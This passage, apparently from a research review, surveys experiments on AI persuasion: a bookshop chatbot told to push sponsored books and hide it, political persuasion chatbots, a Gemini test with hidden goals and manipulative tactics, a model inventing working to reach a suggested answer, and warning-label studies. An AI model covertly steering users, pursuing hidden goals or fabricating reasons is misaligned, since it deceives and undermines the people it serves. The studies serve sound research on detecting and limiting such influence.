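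Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues caught people giving false reasons more directly in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at the time in 13% of these rounds, or about a quarter if those who later said they had suspected something are included. In the other rounds, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The researchers call this choice blindness.

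The same group found this effect with tastes and moral opinions as well as faces. In 2010 they ran a tasting stall in a supermarket and secretly switched the jam or tea that customers had just said they preferred. Customers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and only about half when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In 2012 the group reversed the wording of moral statements on a survey after people had filled it in. When participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for it.

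These experiments involved quick choices with little at stake, and people may keep better track of decisions about a mortgage or a marriage. The experiments also do not show that anyone's original choice was manipulated. But they undermine the assumption that a fluent and specific reason must be the real one. A shopper who says she picked a book because it sounded like a slow-burning mystery may be right, or she may be repeating the chatbot's description. For regulators, this means complaints and satisfaction surveys will miss much of the influence that matters, and some people who do complain will blame the wrong thing.

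### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can itself influence the person, and it often comes from the company that wanted to influence her in the first place. Designers of recommender systems have long known that explanations can persuade. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations make people more likely to accept a recommendation, and that those built on established persuasion techniques change what people select. The effect is strongest when the item already suits the person's tastes, which makes the influence harder for her to notice.

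An explanation can persuade people even when it is false. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which people accepted recommendations because of explanations that were not factual. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes how people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong, and may become worse at spotting the error.

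Valdemar Danry and colleagues tested deliberate deception in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025). Participants judged whether news headlines were true, then saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their judgement. Some verdicts were wrong, and some came with a supporting explanation written by a language model. False verdicts increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. Skill at reflective thinking did not reliably protect people, but they did find an explanation less credible when it didn't logically support the verdict.

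That last result is only mildly reassuring, because an explanation of influence can mislead without containing bad logic. If the shopper asks why the chatbot suggested a certain book, it can reply that she likes slow-burning mysteries and this is one. Even if that is true, the reply omits the retailer's instruction and gives her another reason to buy. She could check a headline against other reports of the same event, but she has no comparable way to check a claim about why she chose something.

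### Which buyers did the chatbot sway?

Even if the logs were complete, the model's reports were accurate and nobody had an interest in misleading the person affected, it would still be impossible in most cases to say whether the system had changed that person's decision.

One version of the bookshop chatbot was instructed to persuade shoppers and hide that it was doing so. Of the people who used it, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% of those who used a version that only placed sponsored books first. Suppose a shopper, Maria, used the first version and chose a sponsored book. We can't tell from these figures whether she would have done so without the persuasion.

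Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the relevant quantity the probability of necessity: the probability that the outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. Nobody can measure it directly, because Maria shopped only once. But an experiment does put limits on it. If p₁ is the share who chose a sponsored book with the persuasion and p₀ the share who did so without it, then

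max(0, p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

For the bookshop, the lower limit is (0.407 − 0.268) ÷ 0.407, or about 34%. The upper limit is 0.407 ÷ 0.407, or 100%.

The range is wide because persuasion can put people off as well as win them over. Shoppers fall into four possible groups, who would choose a sponsored book with or without persuasion, only with it, only without it, or never. The experiment shows that the first and second groups together make up 40.7% of shoppers and the first and third make up 26.8%, but many mixtures of the four groups fit these totals.

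| Share of all shoppers who would choose a sponsored book | If persuasion puts nobody off | If it puts off 10% | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without persuasion | 26.8% | 16.8% | 0% |
| Only with persuasion | 13.9% | 23.9% | 40.7% |
| Only without persuasion | 0% | 10.0% | 26.8% |
| Never | 59.3% | 49.3% | 32.5% |
| **Chance that persuasion was necessary for Maria's choice** | **34%** | **59%** | **100%** |

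In the last column, the persuasion caused every sponsored choice in Maria's group and also deterred every shopper who would have chosen a sponsored book without it. That is far-fetched, but the experiment's results don't rule it out.

If the persuasion never stopped anyone from choosing a sponsored book, the range narrows to its lower limit, 34%. This assumption is called monotonicity, or "no prevention" in epidemiology. It is doubtful in a bookshop, so it is safer to treat 34% as a minimum. Some people dislike a sales pitch and may react against it even if they can't say what bothers them. Chance could also make the assumption false, because the software marked one book in five as sponsored at random each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, and a different conversation could have left a shopper's favourite unsponsored.

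Salvi and colleagues ran the two versions in separate studies, one in January 2026 and the other in February, so even the minimum assumes that the two groups of shoppers were alike. The January study also included the chatbot that persuaded shoppers without being told to hide it. Its rate of 61.2%, compared with the same 26.8%, gives a minimum of 56%. The measured rates all come from samples of about 400 people and could be off by four or five points, so both minimums are approximate.

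Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held someone responsible when the risk doubled, because the probability of necessity must then be above 50%. The chatbot that persuaded more openly meets that threshold, since 61.2% is 2.3 times 26.8%, but the one that hid its persuasion does not, since 40.7% is only 1.5 times 26.8%. A company could thus make its influence harder to prove in any individual case by making it subtler, while still changing the choices of about one shopper in seven.

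More information about Maria would help if it placed her in a group who rarely choose sponsored books without persuasion. Suppose that, among readers with her history, 60% chose one with the persuasion and 6% without. The probability that the persuasion caused her choice would then be at least 90%, so she could be fairly sure that it did. Individual explanations are therefore most feasible when an influence leads people to do something they would almost never have done otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson's detergent experiment is an intermediate case, in which the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. At least half of the students who gave that answer therefore did so because of the pairs, yet hardly any of them mentioned the pairs.

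### What can still be explained

Several kinds of research can give Maria part of what she wants. The most direct kind varies what the chatbot was told. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) adapts the method from the loan example to language models. The adapted method masks words or sentences in the input, runs the model many times because its replies vary, and uses a second program to check each reply for a trait such as toxicity or political slant. The explanation is the part of the input whose removal makes the trait much less likely. In the bookshop, someone could mask the instruction about sponsored books and see whether the chatbot still spoke coolly of the alternatives.

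If the test showed Maria that the chatbot had called two other books slow only because the retailer wanted to sell a third, she could disregard that remark and look at them again, even without knowing whether the remark had changed her mind. But the test requires the full instructions, which the retailer holds, and it won't work if the model learned the behaviour in training, because then the instructions contain no sentence to mask.

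To explain learned behaviour, researchers have to look inside the model. Interpretability research tries to identify which internal computations produce a reply. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a calculation that was too hard for it and suggested an answer. The model wrote out what looked like working, but its internal activity showed that it had started from the suggested answer and chosen an intermediate figure that would lead to it. Hao and colleagues similarly found that patterns linked to sycophancy and deception were strongly active while their models were inventing reasons for leaving Einstein out.

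Such methods might one day show that a companion app's model treats a lonely user differently because she is lonely, which would do much to settle the question of intent. They are not yet reliable enough to offer to users. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Goethals and colleagues observe that these methods need deep expertise, transfer poorly between models and may not produce explanations that the people affected can understand. Even if the methods were reliable, they would explain only the model's side of the conversation.

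Experiments and audits can explain the influence, but only for groups. Salvi and colleagues searched their transcripts for tactics associated with sponsored choices. Caveats and warnings about the other books predicted those choices best, followed by flat, perfunctory descriptions of them. Praise for the sponsored books did not predict the outcome, probably because the chatbot praised them in nearly every conversation. These findings are correlations, because the models adapted their tactics to each shopper, and shoppers who were already wavering may have drawn more warnings. Still, Maria could reread her conversation and look for such warnings.

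Audits of deployed systems are useful in the same way. A user who learns that companion apps often try to make people feel guilty for saying goodbye knows what to watch for. She also has a reason to doubt that her own app's response has much to do with her, though she can't tell from the audit whether she stayed because of it.

For habits, though, one person can sometimes provide her own comparison. Doctors occasionally run trials on a single patient, who alternates between a treatment and a placebo in random order. Anna, whose feed kept her up with posts about house fires, could do something similar by tossing a coin each week to choose between the ranked and chronological feeds, and writing down when she went to bed. After a few months, she would have decent evidence about the feed's effect on her sleep, without seeing the code or understanding her own motives. The method suits effects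 that fade quickly. It would work badly for her political opinions, because accounts she started following in a ranked week would still be in her feed the week after. It could not help Maria, because she chose her book only once.

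## Controlled experiments: how far AI moves people, and whether they notice

Experiments can measure how far an AI system moves people on average, but they can't show whether the bookshop chatbot changed Maria's choice. Researchers can also ask participants afterwards whether they noticed anything. Most of the research so far is on chatbots, and political opinion is the most studied outcome.

### Arguing about politics

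*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments in which British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. The experiments produced 76,977 usable sets of answers on 707 issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers instructed the model to argue for one side. A control group had no such conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

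Across all the conditions the researchers tested, people moved an average of 9.4 points towards the chatbots' side, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. The GPT-4o conversations lasted a few minutes, and between 36% and 42% of their effect remained a month later.

Worries about AI persuasion have often focused on personalised messages. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising them, using information such as participants' age, party and explanations of their own views. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average. Model size mattered more, with a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training associated with about 1.6 extra points. The later training that shapes how a model responds could matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months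 apart and probably equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change a participant's mind most. At each turn, a small open model generated at least twelve replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o's. A campaign could therefore build a persuasive AI system without the largest models or the safeguards their developers add.

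### More facts, less accuracy

The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

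Persuasion with facts was often honest, because 81% of the chatbots' claims were broadly accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points. Conversations under those settings contained an average of 22 checkable claims, of which about 30% were inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with roughly one for the average version of the chatbot.

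David Rand, a senior author, attributes the errors to a model running out of good facts when pressed to keep producing them. On this view, the errors are a by-product of making so many claims and do not themselves persuade. The researchers tested this by telling one model to make things up, which did not make it more persuasive. The test was rather weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

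Even if falsehoods do not make the chatbot more persuasive, the number of claims makes it hard to call this influence honest persuasion. Hardly anyone can check 22 claims during a short chat, and a participant who gives way because there are so many has not really examined the argument. Whether that is manipulation depends on the definition. On Klenk's account it would be, if whoever set up the chatbot chose the method because it works and did not care whether the claims were true.

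### Voters in three elections

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the British study, had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, about two months before the 2024 presidential election. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than human experts in written conversations.

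Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with 1,530 and 2,118 participants, and the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump. Consistent with that, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the effect again reached double figures when the chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. They also report that about a third of the effect on candidate preference persisted after a month, close to the figure from the British study.

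The American conversations shifted ratings but seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist quoted there, thinks the chatbot makes people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

Facts were again central, and the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. The researchers told the chatbots to stay factual, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

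Participants in both studies knew they were talking to an AI, and Nature Asia (2025) reports that Lin's participants also knew it would try to persuade them. The results therefore show that AI can change people's minds without hiding that it is an AI. They do not show how much the warning protected people, because every participant received it.

Everyday political influence may be less obvious than a debate. Jacob Teeny, a persuasion researcher, gave Science News the example of someone who asks a chatbot about a dish for dinner and learns that it is Kamala Harris's favourite.

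### Google DeepMind's test for manipulation

The political experiments measured how much people's views changed, whether or not manipulation caused the change. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure manipulation separately. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, which is close to the view Gorin criticised.

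In each country, one study concerned public policy, one finance and one health. Participants supported or opposed a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. A comparison group read a set of cards that favoured one option. A second group talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one option but was instructed not to deceive anyone. The third group also talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal and was instructed to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.

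Afterwards, participants stated their view again, and the researchers counted two kinds of change. People who had started on the side opposite the chatbot's counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who already leaned the chatbot's way counted as strengthening their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, for instance from 60 to 80.

The researchers also tested whether people would act on their views. They offered participants a petition to sign or an adviser to consult, and then a chance to back their choice with some of their bonus payment, by donating it, investing it or spending it on a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, but participants did not learn this until the end.

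| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated some of their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Invested some of their bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Spent some of their bonus on the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

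The switching figures cover only people who started on the other side. Akbulut and colleagues report their results mainly as odds ratios, which can make effects look larger than they are. The odds of switching are the number of people who switched divided by the number who did not. In the finance studies, the odds were 327 to 175 with manipulative tactics and 153 to 282 with the cards, giving an odds ratio of 3.44. The share of people who switched was 35% with the cards and 65% with manipulative tactics, which is less than double.

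Gemini influenced people most in finance, possibly because they learned more about the funds by asking questions than by reading cards. If so, some of the effect is ordinary teaching. In health, the chatbot without manipulative tactics did no better than the cards, and did slightly worse at strengthening people's existing preferences. Participants found it repetitive and not very helpful, perhaps because Gemini is built to be cautious about medical matters. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They were written as reviews by other users, while the finance cards gave analysts' opinions. The ranking of the three subjects therefore depends partly on how persuasive the cards were.

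Effects on behaviour were weaker than effects on opinion. The chatbots reliably persuaded more people to risk their own money only in the finance studies. In the policy studies, they raised the share who agreed to sign a petition from 34% to about 40%, but the small rise in donations could easily be due to chance. The difference is unsurprising, since signing a petition costs nothing and donating does.

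Answers differed between countries on every measure. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, for example, they were more willing to act on their final view, although fewer of them had strengthened it. These comparisons combine people who read cards with people who talked to Gemini, so they show that responses to the tasks varied by country, but are weaker evidence that the chatbot's influence did.

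### Do more manipulative tactics have more effect?

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the chatbot used manipulative tactics. They counted eight cues in its replies, including appeals to guilt or fear, false urgency, maligning other groups, and making people doubt their own perception or the sources around them. Another language model labelled the cues in every reply from the policy studies. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a goal and told not to deceive.

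The counts are approximate. The language model's verdicts matched those of outside experts about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched those of human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. People also disagree about whether a warning is an appeal to fear or a fair description of a risk.

In the policy studies, more than three times as many replies contained manipulative cues when Gemini was instructed to manipulate as when it was not, yet people were about equally likely to switch sides (49% and 46%). Appeals to fear or guilt seemed to backfire, since participants were less likely to move toward the chatbot's position in conversations that contained them. Participants were more likely to move toward it when the chatbot maligned other groups or cast doubt on outside sources. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct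 for how many they tested. Gemini may also have appealed to fear and guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

Telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics did make a difference in the health studies. With those instructions, 55% of participants switched, compared with 41% without them, a gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. The gap was smaller in finance, where the tactics helped strengthen existing preferences. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so nobody knows which tactics, if any, were responsible for these gaps.

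In pre-release testing, counting a model's manipulative replies and measuring its effects on people therefore cannot replace each other. A model might use many manipulative tactics that fail, or change many minds with few recognisable tactics. The failed tactics would still be a process harm under the researchers' definition.

Participants also rated the chatbot, which gives some idea of what they noticed. In the finance studies, Gemini had a hidden goal of steering them towards one fund, both with and without the manipulative tactics. Participants still mostly agreed that its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5. The average was almost the same in both conditions.

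### The bookshop, version by version

The political chatbots argued openly, and DeepMind's participants could see which option the chatbot favoured. Persuasion is easier to hide in shopping advice, because shoppers expect an assistant to recommend something. Salvi and colleagues used five versions of their bookshop to measure how much different kinds of promotion changed people's choices and how often people noticed. The four chatbot versions ran on five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ reliably between models.

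| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot with a label and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
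| Persuading chatbot with instructions to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked one about 20% of the time. People using the search page did so 22.4% of the time, barely more. Putting a book first evidently does little when it was picked at random and may not suit the shopper. A real retailer would promote books that match the search, so the often-quoted comparison with the chatbot's 61.2% probably exaggerates chatbots' advantage over ordinary search advertising. The neutral chatbot was at the same disadvantage, because the sponsored books it showed were also picked at random.

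The persuading chatbot rarely told outright lies about the books. Besides warning shoppers about the other books, it described the sponsored ones at greater length and related them to the shopper's tastes. Its language was less analytical for sponsored books than for the rest. This differs from the political experiments, where presenting many facts worked best. A novel offers fewer facts to argue about than a tax policy, and omissions about a book are harder to check than a false statistic.

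In the fourth version, the researchers warned shoppers beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and every sponsored book carried a visible label. The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than without the warning and label, a difference that chance could explain. A rough calculation from the published margins of error puts the true effect between a slight increase and a drop of about 12 points. The warning and label may have helped a little, but they clearly did not bring the share close to the neutral chatbot's 26.8%. The models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

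Models instructed to hide their persuasion were less persuasive. They tailored their pitches less and described the other books more fully, and the share of participants choosing a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points. A company that hid its persuasion would therefore lose some sales, but it might well accept that to avoid a public scandal.

### What shoppers noticed

To measure detection, the researchers asked shoppers whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Shoppers who saw no bias scored zero, and the others scored the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored. The average scores are in the table.

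With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of shoppers reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. With the version that hid its persuasion, 14.6% reported bias, and 68% of the books they named were sponsored. Shoppers who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, but most reported none, even when the chatbot had not been told to hide its persuasion.

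Accuracy was only 35.1% for the labelled version, which is harder to interpret because the answers had been on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that shoppers noticed the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have known that the system was selling something without considering it biased, and the question measured only whether they saw bias.

These answers don't show whether a shopper knew the chatbot had influenced her choice. She could notice the sales pitch and wrongly believe it hadn't affected her, or pick a sponsored book for her own reasons and later blame the chatbot.

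### Would they keep the book?

After choosing, shoppers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots created real conviction, since people talked into books they did not want should have been more likely to take the money.

That conclusion seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, and most shoppers in every version gave theirs up for a dollar. People who care so little about a book will give it up at similar rates whether they found it themselves or a chatbot sold it to them. The test makes it unlikely that shoppers felt worse off with the promoted books, but it provides little evidence about what would happen with a product they badly wanted or had paid for.

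The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same choice again. In the persuading versions, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points from around a third, a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The share barely changed among users of the search page.

Most shoppers who had kept the book stood by their choice after learning about the influence, but some changed their minds. The share keeping it fell as much among shoppers who had seen the warning and labels as among those who had not, which suggests that even the shoppers who saw the labels learned something new from the full explanation. Some may also have been embarrassed, and given up the book to show that they were not easily led, whatever they thought of it.

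### Summaries and heartbeats

A system can influence people without arguing with them. On Amazon, an AI-written paragraph beginning "Customers say" summarises a product's reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how such summaries affect judgement. They asked 278 Americans to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some rubbish bags for a friend. Participants rated each product three times: after reading its description, after seeing either the AI summary or some customer reviews, and after seeing the other. The researchers kept the structure of Amazon's summaries but reversed some of their content, so that a camera with fast autofocus in one version had slow autofocus in the other.

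People's opinions moved in the direction of the summary, and moved further when it was negative. Order mattered most. Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. When the two conflicted, people sided more with the reviews. This is mildly reassuring about shoppers who read both, but a site that puts the summary at the top gives it more influence, and many shoppers will never scroll to the reviews.

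Participants consistently rated customer reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even where the summaries had changed their ratings more. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. It fits the older findings that people are poor judges of what influenced them, but the evidence is indirect, because people can be right about which source they found more helpful even if another influenced them more. A better test would ask people how much each source had changed their minds and compare their estimates with the measured changes.

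Hidden sensors give people even fewer clues that an AI is influencing them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with GPT-4 Turbo about everyday opinions they held while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the researchers passed these measurements to the model, with instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and never mention the signals. Each participant had four conversations and learned about the sensing only after the second.

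Before they knew, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received their signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 cases with the signals and 12 of 46 without. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range from near zero to about one point.

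This is an early result from only 24 participants, and it is unclear whether the signals themselves made the difference. When the researchers withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to think about the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Those instructions might help a chatbot even without any measurements. A preliminary test is some evidence against that explanation. Judges almost always saw emotional adaptation in replies when the model had both the signals and the instructions, but in only 15% of cases when it had the instructions alone. However, the test did not measure whether the replies persuaded anyone.

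After participants learned about the sensing, the advantage in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The disclosure may not be the cause, because it always came halfway through the session, when people may also have been tired or bored with arguing. The effect on their opinions did not clearly change. They may have become more critical of the chatbot while remaining just as open to its influence, but the study was too small to tell.

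### Outside the paid session

In all these experiments the researchers could count on people's attention, but a real campaign has to find people willing to talk to its chatbot. If a chatbot moves the opposition voters who use it by 10 points, but only one in fifty uses it, the average shift among opposition voters is 0.2 points, before the other side has replied. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would volunteer for long, fact-filled political discussions, and Vargiu and Nai point out that voters outside an experiment hear competing messages and can ignore the ones they dislike.

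This objection is weaker for shopping assistants and companion apps, because their users have already started the conversation for their own reasons. An assistant that millions of people consult about everyday matters does not need to recruit anyone for a political debate.

Single-session experiments also don't show what happens as people get used to a system. The follow-up surveys measured only how quickly the effect of one or two conversations fades. Trust might grow with every useful answer, making an occasional sales pitch more effective. People might instead learn to recognise the pitch, as many have learned to skip the advertisements above their search results. None of these experiments measured habitual use, so they provide almost no evidence about companion apps that try to keep their users from leaving.

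The stakes were also low, so the effects could be larger or smaller when more is at stake. People think harder about a mortgage than about a free ebook, which may protect them. But a lender has more to gain from each customer than a bookseller, would choose its targets more carefully, and could test thousands of variations on real customers. Salvi and colleagues expect that a retailer who matched its promotions to the shopper could achieve larger effects than they found.

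Most participants were adults from survey panels who had agreed to take part in research. The people regulators worry about most, such as children and people in the middle of a breakdown, are largely missing, and Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the subjects they left out. No ethics board would let researchers test whether a chatbot can talk a vulnerable person out of her savings, so experiments like these stop well short of the significant harm that the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires.

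## Experiments with labels, warnings and explanations

Lin and colleagues warned everyone in their election experiments that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so those experiments can't show how much such a warning helps. Several teams tested this in 2026 by warning some people and not others, using two kinds of disclosure. An identity disclosure tells people that they are dealing with an AI system. An intent disclosure tells them what the system is trying to make them believe or do, and on whose behalf.

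### The persuasion knowledge model

Much of this work draws on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), a consumer research paper that describes how people learn what persuaders want, which tactics they use and how to cope with them. Under the model's "change-of-meaning principle", people respond differently to something once they recognise it as a tactic. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of Instagram influencers, whose followers took their posts for a friend's recommendations until they learned about sponsorship.

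The model implies that a disclosure will do little if people already know the information in it or can't use it at the time. Research by Campbell and Kirmani, summarised in the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, found that whether people infer a persuasive motive depends on how readily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare. Someone busy comparing five novels may have little. People also don't always resist a tactic they recognise, since a customer can see through a sales pitch for a coat and still want to buy it.

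### Naming the machine or naming its aim

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared the two kinds of disclosure directly. They recruited 1,500 UK adults in late July 2026, a week before the EU began requiring that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a 100-point scale, chatted with a GPT-5.6 model for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The survey presented the chat as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The researchers gave the model the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, including an instruction not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

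The control group saw a plain chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a notice that they were about to talk to a chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with more information: the position the chatbot would argue for, the opening of its instructions word for word, the order to hide its goal, and a note that it would use facts and expert opinions. Their banner added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot had no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt.

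Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated the difference between the two disclosures at 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 to 9.3. The intent disclosure had an estimated protective effect on all 60 issues.

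The AI label's lack of effect needed a separate test, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. A small or noisy study would fail to find one too. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Before collecting any data, they chose a margin of 3.7 points, about 0.15 standard deviations, and decided to treat anything smaller as practically no effect. They then tested whether the data ruled out a reduction of 3.7 points or more, and whether the data ruled out an increase of that size. Both tests succeed when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

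−3.7 < lower end of the interval, and upper end of the interval < 3.7

The adjusted difference between the label and no label was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so the label counted as equivalent to no label. The equivalence margin of 3.7 points was fairly generous, since a drop that large would have removed almost 30% of the chatbot's effect. The interval is more informative because it is consistent with a reduction of at most about two points, or a sixth of the effect.

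Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. The more likely explanation is that they already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. In the control group, which saw no label, 98% said they had been talking to one, and 29.5% even remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr do not extend the finding to posts in a feed, where people may not know who or what produced the text.

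People who received the intent disclosure were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, and they argued back more, both silently and in the chat. In the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of the control group. They also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, though they were hardly angrier. These reactions fit the persuasion knowledge model. However, the researchers asked about them only after measuring opinions, so the experiment can't show that the reactions caused the resistance.

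About half of the chatbot's effect remained despite the disclosure. One reason is that a fifth of the third group did not correctly recall it. Among people who took it in, the disclosure reduced the effect by an estimated 8.6 points, which would still leave a shift of four or five points. Some of the remaining shift may be reasonable, since a biased advocate can have good arguments.

The card bundled several pieces of information, and any of them could have caused the effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a much vaguer warning worked about as well. The warning said that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed housing policy or another political question with a model that usually argued against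 their initial view. Overall, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. Their opinions moved 3.5 points less than the control group's, compared with 3.2 points less for people who saw only the general warning. This is the most direct evidence on whether detail matters, but it is imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the extra detail could have reduced the movement by up to about three points more than the general warning alone.

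### Warnings about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about a chatbot that takes the user's side. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with the chatbot, such as a time they had excluded someone. They had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

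The first group saw no banner above the chat. The second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, not human. The third saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning and a statement that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

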